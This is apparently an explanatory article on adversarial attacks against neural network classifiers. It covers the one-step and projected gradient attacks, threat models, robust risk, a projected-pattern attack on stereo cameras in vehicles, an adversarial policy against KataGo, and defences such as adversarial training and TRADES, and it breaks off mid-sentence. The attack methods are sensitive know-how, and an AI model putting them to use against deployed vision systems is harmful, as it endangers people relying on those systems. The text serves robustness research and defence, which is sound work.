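# Worst-case analysis and uncertainty quantification as responses to adversarial attacks on neural networks

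## What adversarial attacks are and how they are measured

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input that makes its output wrong. The standard case is an attack on an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. Someone adjusts the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had named the object correctly now gives another name, often with high confidence. An input deliberately changed within a stated limit to cause such an error is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for sound recordings and malware filters. Ordinary testing gives little warning of the problem, because a network can be right on more than 99% of unaltered test images and wrong on more than 90% of the same images after an attack.

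### Scores, loss and gradient

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection, has 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the list contains 3,072 numbers. The network multiplies these by its *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one score per class, such as "cat" or "truck", and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A formula called the softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as the network's confidence in each class.

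The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The common cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence on the correct class, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. To train the network, a computer calculates the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

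Backpropagation, the procedure that computes these gradients, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes this gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the direction in which to nudge that value to increase the loss.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such attacks to two groups that worked independently. One came from computer security, where spammers had long disguised their emails to get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treats evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the input that the classifier scores as most harmless, within a maximum distance of the original.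 The attack follows the gradient downhill and, whenever a step goes past the limit, moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region.

Biggio and colleagues mainly tested classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold. Small neural networks appeared much more robust because their output was nearly flat over wide regions, so the gradient there was close to zero and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the attack succeeded against the networks far more often.

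The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on deep image networks and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. In every network they studied, they found a hardly visible change for each sample they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled all the altered photographs as ostriches.

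Random noise is far less harmful to these networks than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the networks still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none labeled correctly. The failures also carried over from one trained network to another. Examples that Szegedy and colleagues built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20% of the time, while larger random noise never fooled the second network.

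### The one-step attack and its repeated version

The original search for the smallest change was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes a picture $x$, its correct label $y$, the network's weights $\theta$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much any pixel value may change. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss $L$ and uses backpropagation to find the gradient of $L$ with respect to the picture. The attacker then uses only the sign of each gradient entry, raising the pixel value by $\varepsilon$ where the entry is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. In the resulting picture $x'$, almost every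 pixel value has changed by $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such a crude step to the largely linear behaviour of networks and the large number of inputs in an image. For example, if a score is a weighted sum of 100,000 inputs, changing each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 1,000 times the average size of a weight. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 3 times the average size, assuming the weights are of similar size. This would explain why an attack can succeed without changing any single pixel much, and also why random noise has so little effect.

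On CIFAR-10, the method raised one network's error rate to 87%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 96.6%. A change of roughly one brightness level out of 255 was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, a larger photograph classifier, assigned to an example image.

A single step relies on the loss rising in a straight line all the way to the limit, which it often does not. Projected gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it as follows:

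1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from where it began, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the last picture.

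In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

In their CIFAR-10 attacks, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so seven steps are enough to reach that limit and then change direction. The figures below are all for one network, which they had trained on attacked images to make it more resistant to attack.

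| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Projected gradient, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

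The network and the perturbation limit were the same for the one-step and 20-step attacks, so the ten-point drop in apparent robustness came from the better search. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much further a still better search could lower it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient-based searches had little left to find. They acknowledge that there could still be an isolated point with a much higher loss that no run reached.

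### Threat models and distances

The last two rows of the table differ from the others in what the attacker knows. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed, and a claim of robustness means little without one. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute exact gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no access to the internals, but can train a substitute network, attack it and hope that the attack also works on the target, as it did often enough in the experiments on digits. The attacker can also send the target chosen inputs and use its answers.

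Keeping a model's details secret gives limited protection. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker 100 sample files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and the target's labels for them. By training a substitute on those files, the attacker could evade the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. For the CIFAR-10 network, success depended heavily on how the substitute was trained. Attacks built on a copy trained in the same hardened way lowered the target's accuracy by 23 points, while those built on an ordinary copy lowered it by barely more than one.

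The other half of a threat model is the *perturbation set*, all the versions of an input that the attacker may use. Most research on images defines it as every image within a certain distance of the original. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the L-infinity distance is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which combines the changes over the whole picture.

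A common limit for colour images is an L-infinity distance of 8/255. On the 0–255 scale, this lets each red, green or blue value move up or down by at most 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That is about 3% of the range, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Which of two changes is larger can depend on whether we measure them by L-infinity or L2 distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving every value in the image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.7. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, which is far larger than the first change by L-infinity but smaller by L2.

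Neither distance measures what people care about, which is whether the picture still shows the same thing. Both are convenient substitutes that are reasonable only while the limit is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey, and nobody should blame a classifier for failing on that. Pixel distance makes no sense for PDF files, so researchers counted added keywords instead.

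### Standard and robust risk

With the perturbation set fixed, it is possible to state exactly what ordinary testing leaves out. The *standard risk* of a network is its expected loss over the data it will meet, here a distribution $D$ of pictures and labels:

$$R_{\text{standard}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The *robust risk* puts a maximum inside the expectation. Each picture counts at the worst loss that any allowed change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $S$ can produce:

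$$R_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The robust risk is an average over pictures, with the worst possible change made to each one. A network with a low robust risk may still fail badly on a few pictures.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. One minus the standard risk is the *standard accuracy*, the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. One minus the robust risk is the *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly at every point of their perturbation sets. Suppose a network classifies nine of ten test pictures correctly, but for four of those nine, some allowed change would make the network misclassify the picture. Its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. An attacker who finds such a change for only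 three of the four will report a robust accuracy of 60%. An attack can therefore give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and the accuracies under attack in the table above are such estimates.

### An attack on depth perception

Attacks can also use physical objects in front of a camera, without editing pixels directly. In September 2026 a team led from the University of Florida published an attack on stereo cameras, which cars, drones and robots use to judge distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and computes its distance from the shift between them, with a larger shift meaning a nearer object. Stripes disrupt this matching because, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, each element of a repeating pattern resembles its neighbours, so several shifts fit about equally well and the software may choose a wrong one.

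In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to control the estimated distance. With simple repeating patterns, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack could trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Both classical matching algorithms and neural networks were vulnerable.

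But repetition alone may not be enough. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, a plain repeating patch 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute their success to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so the specific pattern and camera probably matter a lot.

The stripes are plainly visible, and an attacker can choose them without computing a gradient. The definition of robust risk can still cover them if the loss is the error in metres and the perturbation set is the patterns that someone could project, but that set is much harder to write down than "every value within 8/255". Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, also notes that regularly spaced objects, such as a striped fence, can cause the same error with no attacker present.

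One response to such failures is worst-case analysis, an attempt to determine whether any perturbation in a fixed set can make the network fail. Another is uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far to trust each prediction so that the system can decline to answer, or call in a person, when the estimate is low.

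## Why a successful attack calls for worst-case reasoning

One adversarial example does not discredit an average. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy gets one picture in a hundred wrong anyway, and nobody should be surprised to see one of them. The case for looking at the worst input needs three premises:

1. Standard accuracy estimates how often the network is right on inputs from one fixed distribution, the one that produced the test set.
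2. An attacker chooses the input, within the limits of the threat model, so the network no longer receives ordinary draws from that distribution.
3. A search, for instance one that follows the gradient, can find failures that are too rare for random testing to turn up.

If all three hold, average performance can be excellent while the failure rate under attack is close to 100%. An attacker who searches can succeed if the perturbation set contains any failure, and the maximum inside the robust risk measures whether it does.

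The case for worst-case reasoning depends mostly on the attacker's ability to search for failing inputs, since otherwise a large enough random test would be sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the system would probably look the same as one that never fails. But an attacker who can compute the failing input can cause the failure every time.

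If the attacker can choose any input, robust risk is not a strict enough measure. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the worst-case risk as the highest loss on any input the distribution can produce. Computing it would require searching the whole input space and already knowing the right label everywhere, so the paper treats robust risk as a workable substitute. But robust risk is still an average over starting pictures, and an attacker who is free to pick the starting picture will pick one of the easiest to attack. A robust accuracy of 90% at a limit of 4/255 gives no information about those samples, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out.

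### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

Suppose a classifier answers "cat" when a weighted sum of the pixel values is above zero. The picture has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so $n = 150{,}528$ values, and every weight has the same size $w$, though the signs differ. An attacker who moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the score by

$$n\,\varepsilon\,w.$$

If a coin flip decides the direction for each value instead, the total change has mean zero and standard deviation

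$$\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,w.$$

The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388. Suppose a picture's score is ten of these standard deviations above zero. Random noise of size $\varepsilon$ will change the label about once in $10^{23}$ tries, which in any practical test means never. The attacker can change the label by moving each value by 10/388 of $\varepsilon$, less than 3% of the size of the noise.

The square-root factor also applies when the weights are unequal. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for any linear classifier, random noise typically has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change, measured by L2 distance. It also shows that an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change about 10 times as long as the smallest one, which is still far below the factor of 388 for random noise.

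Neural networks are not linear, so this reasoning may not fully apply to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks built from many linear pieces along straight lines through the input space. Lines in the direction of the one-step attack crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions, which is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that attacks succeed because networks are too linear around each input.

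The distances, however, come out roughly as a linear model predicts. For a linear classifier, the error rate $\mu$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per value fixes the distance to the nearest error:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image that noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as much. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the formula with the nearest errors that projected gradient descent could find, and most test images lay close to it. For a photograph of a panda, noise of typical length 31.4 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246 and the attack found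 one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found another at 0.024, so the linear picture gives the rough scale and not much more.

### Large noise and small attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove how badly random sampling does near a flat boundary. If the boundary is at L2 distance $\varepsilon$ and the tester draws points evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the picture, the chance that one draw crosses it is at most

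$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

If the noise is up to ten times as long as the attack, this probability is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and below $10^{-328}$ for the larger image, which has 150,528 values.

They then tried it on trained networks. For each image that a gradient-based attack could fool, they drew 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack, and counted the image as failing if any of them changed the label. The figures for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs are medians over several two-class problems. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

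| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by noise up to 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise succeeded much more often here than the bound for a flat boundary allows. The real boundaries may curve towards the picture, or the attack may not have found the shortest way across, in which case the true ratio would be larger than ten. Even so, 2,000 draws of much larger noise missed almost all the vulnerable ImageNet pictures.

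Sutton and colleagues found that training on noisy images barely reduced the share of images open to attack and lowered accuracy a lot, although Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance to the nearest error. Noise is more useful in randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image.

### How unusual the failures are

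A failure that noise almost never hits may be real and still irrelevant to ordinary use. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, examines whether a successful attack is a fair guide to the risk from random changes of the same size. An attack's success rate records only whether it hit a failure, so Rossolini also measured how common failures are in the neighbourhood of the attack. The measure is the *directional noisy risk*. Take the direction $v$ in which an attack moved the picture, draw Gaussian noise $z$, add $\kappa$ times $v$ and rescale the result to the attack's limit:

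$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\kappa v + z}{\lVert \kappa v + z\rVert}$$

The directional noisy risk is the probability that the network misclassifies the input $x$ after noise $\eta$ is added. At $\kappa = 0$, $\eta$ is plain noise, and as the concentration parameter $\kappa$ grows, $\eta$ approaches the attack. Rossolini's reference value for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the number of input values, which is a little under 20 for ImageNet pictures. At that setting, the noise is only slightly aligned with the attack, at an average angle of about 87 degrees.

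On ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, projected gradient descent with 20 steps fooled the network on every image. Its directional noisy risk was 0.015 at the reference value of $\kappa$. Rossolini also built an attack that adds noise during the search to favour directions surrounded by other failures, and its risk was 0.106. The attack that looks strongest by success rate had therefore found very narrow failures. The weak one-step attack often ranked second by noisy risk.

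Part of the gap comes from the L-infinity scaling. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, the largest is typically between four and five standard deviations from zero. Rescaling the noise so that its largest value meets the limit leaves an ordinary value at around a fifth of the limit, whereas an attack can change every value by the full limit. The L2 results avoid this problem, and they show a smaller gap. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 1, the 20-step attack again fooled a smaller network on every image, and the attack's noisy risk at the reference value was 0.108, against 0.43 for the best version of the noise-seeking attack.

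At low $\kappa$, the network already had low confidence on most of the high-risk images. Confident predictions failed in large numbers only when the noise pointed strongly towards the attack. Rossolini takes this as a reason to keep using uncertainty estimates for natural noise, even if they are unreliable under attack.

Other work also suggests that adversarial errors differ from ordinary ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, where people hesitate too, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the search for adversarial examples to images that the task could produce eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors.

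Robust accuracy measures only whether a harmful change to a picture exists, not how many there are. So a defence that removed all but one of the harmful changes to each picture would still have a robust accuracy of zero, the same as no defence. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) proposes a second measure, adversarial sparsity, to tell such cases apart.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

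Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the perturbation set leaves out the inputs a real attacker would use. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about corner cases, which is that the set contains inputs too strange to matter. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, since the viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate it. An attacker can also submit unmodified pictures until the network gets one wrong. A defence that gives up standard accuracy for robust accuracy makes this attack easier.

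They tested this on the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had made robust to L-infinity changes. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on how much, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six tries.

This is a strong objection to the usual perturbation set, but it does not justify relying on average-case performance. If the attacker has more options than the threat model allowed, the worst case can only get worse. Go provides an example with no distance limit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, using less than 14% of KataGo's own training computation. The opponent could only make legal moves. It won more than 97% of games against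 KataGo at superhuman settings, and still 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. Human experts could learn its strategy and beat KataGo themselves, exploiting a weakness that KataGo's record against strong players had not revealed.

Carlini and colleagues defend the small distances on other grounds. They grant that a network that resists small pixel changes may not resist realistic attacks, but think that a network that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That seems right in general, but it is a weaker argument about a particular system. An attacker with a sticker cannot set thousands of pixel values one by one, and so may be unable to cause a failure that exists within 8/255.

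A related doubt is whether real attackers use the methods that researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders cannot see the gradients and the input features constrain one another. It concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in that setting.

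But the argument for worst-case reasoning depends on an attacker being able to search for a damaging input, which can be done without gradients. Uesato and colleagues broke several published defences using only the network's outputs, comparing its scores at pairs of nearby points to estimate which way to change the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) likewise considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one each time. Whether attackers will make this effort is an empirical question about each system, and for many systems they may well not.

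### Security and natural noise

The rarity of an error gives little protection against someone who is looking for it. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees in it with the view that the volume of errors should matter. The one-step attack picks out a single point near each picture, and although that point has no volume, it is very likely an error on most undefended networks. Security depends on whether an error is easy to find and repeat. Goodfellow would weigh standard accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a hardened model was worth its loss of standard accuracy only if attackers using the specified threat model would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

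With natural noise, nobody is searching for inputs that make the network fail, so the objection about corner cases is much stronger. The failure rate then matters. If a vision system fails on one noisy frame in a billion, a thousand cars processing 30 frames a second will have two or three failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one wrong frame can do. A successful attack does little to help estimate this rate, and the ResNet-50 result shows how much performance under noise and under attack can differ.

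If no change in the perturbation set causes an error, then no natural noise within that set will either. But fog and glare can easily change pixels by more than 8/255, so a guarantee for changes up to that size may not cover them. Natural disturbances also don't always resemble independent noise on each pixel. The striped fence that confuses a stereo camera is one example. For systems with no attacker, measuring the worst few percent of cases may be more sensible than measuring the single worst one.

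### What an attack proves

A successful attack proves that a failure exists. Anyone can check it by running the altered input through the network, regardless of how the attacker found that input. The proof applies only to that network and that input, and doesn't show how common such failures are.

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Uesato and colleagues define a network's *obscurity* to an attack as the difference between its true robust risk and the risk measured with that attack. They measured it for five defences by attacking them again with better methods. One defence, which cleaned up ImageNet pictures before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to 0%. Another, which used random transformations, fell from 36% to below 1%. Also in 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported getting around seven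 of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

Failed attacks can still count as evidence when the attacker understood the defence and tried hard to break it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack works, and an experimenter can only keep failing to refute that. Uesato and colleagues attacked five defences, and only Mądry and colleagues' training on attacked images stayed near its original figure, 47% on CIFAR-10.

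## Training and testing against the strongest attack found

The defence that held up when Uesato and colleagues attacked it again was training on attacked images, which researchers call *adversarial training*. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low standard risk. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low robust risk, which puts a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

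The inner maximum is the attacker's task, to find the most harmful allowed change for the weights as they stand. The outer minimum is the defender's task, to choose weights for which even that change does little damage. For a network of useful size nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training uses an attack in its place. On CIFAR-10, one step of the training that Mądry and colleagues used goes as follows:

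1. Take a batch of training pictures and their labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and attack every picture with seven steps of projected gradient descent, within the limit of 8/255.
3. Run the attacked pictures through the network and compute the average loss against the original, correct labels.
4. Keep the attacked pictures fixed, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

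The next batch then faces a new attack, computed against the new weights.

Step 4 does not account for how new weights would change the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this omission if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked training pictures still fell steadily.

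Training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It also requires larger networks, because the boundary between classes has to go around the whole box of allowed changes to each input, not just a single point. Some of Mądry and colleagues' small networks learned well from unaltered pictures but gave the same answer to every input when trained this way.

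### When the training attack is too weak

Suppose the attack in step 2 returns the change $\hat\delta$. Since $\hat\delta$ is only one of the allowed changes,

$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Training therefore lowers only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. That bound can fall because the network has become harder to fool or because the attack has become worse at finding failures. Lowering an upper bound, by contrast, would eventually force the true loss down.

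Training against a one-step attack can go badly wrong. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for CIFAR-10 networks trained against a single gradient-sign step, with and without a random start. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test.

| Limit | Standard accuracy, one-step training | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, with random start |
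|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| 8/255 | 84.9% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| 12/255 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the perturbation limit is small, the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation set, so a one-step attack lands near the worst point. At a limit of 8/255, the network had learned to resist almost nothing except the one point that the attack tries. This failure does not show up in its standard accuracy. Starting the attack from a random point only raises the limit at which the failure occurs.

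The same problem affects testing. The paper's improved one-step method scored 51.3% at 8/255 against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.4% against AutoAttack.

### The price in standard accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that such a loss can be unavoidable and proves this for an artificial problem.

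For example, suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features is Gaussian with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin flip, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, they can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

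No cleverer classifier can have both. After the attack, an input with label $+1$ and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered input with label $-1$ and a wrong strong feature. To be robust, the classifier has to answer $+1$, and to be as accurate as possible on unaltered inputs it has to answer $-1$. If its standard error is at most $\gamma$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma,$$

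which is $19\gamma$ here. A standard accuracy of 99% therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, however much training data there is.

In the artificial problem, the attack makes one class indistinguishable from the other. The key question is whether the same is true of photographs. If people can still recognise the object in every allowed version of a picture, the picture contains enough information to identify it, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in principle. The theorem doesn't show whether training can find it.

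TRADES, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, lets the trainer choose how much accuracy to pay. It starts from the fact that robust error has two parts: inputs that the network gets wrong unaltered, and inputs that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the boundary. A network with 90% standard accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The objective has a term for each:

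$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of confidences. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term penalises any change of answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger $\beta$ makes the network more stable but less accurate. Bartoldson and colleagues used $\beta = 5$.

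In practice, adversarially trained networks have nearly always been less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A defended network beat its counterpart in only two cases, each time by about 0.4 points. About half the comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one, but the exact matches on CIFAR-10 give a similar gap of 7.9 points.

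Adversarial training may be able to sacrifice much less standard accuracy than it has so far. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a method that raised both standard and robust accuracy using a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The method adds a term to adversarial training that pulls the classifier's internal representation of each attacked picture towards the diffusion model's representation of the original with a little noise added. On CIFAR-10, their best network went from 94.35% to 95.13% standard accuracy and from 71.31% to 72.03% robust accuracy. One ImageNet network gained about two points on each. Training took only 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

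Some evidence for a strict trade-off between accuracy and robustness is weaker than it looks. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised a network's standard accuracy from 90.5% to 95.6% by inserting constant-valued pixels between the real ones. The paper reports that robustness fell, but the original network scored only 0.01% under AutoAttack, so it had almost no robustness to lose.

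Much of the observed loss of accuracy probably comes from too little data and an imperfect training signal. Nobody has shown how much accuracy would still be lost on photographs with enough data and the best possible training signal.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured for each defence. Some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026, show how the figure has moved:

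| Training | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (limit 7.9/255) | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Extra unlabeled pictures | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Larger network, extra pictures | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 50 million generated pictures | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated pictures | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

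Since 2019 the numbers in both columns have risen together, largely because models were trained on more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so the later entries rely on images from generative models.

The top entry is from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their network trained on 500 million samples, with one real picture for every seven generated ones, and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They chose its size with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs:

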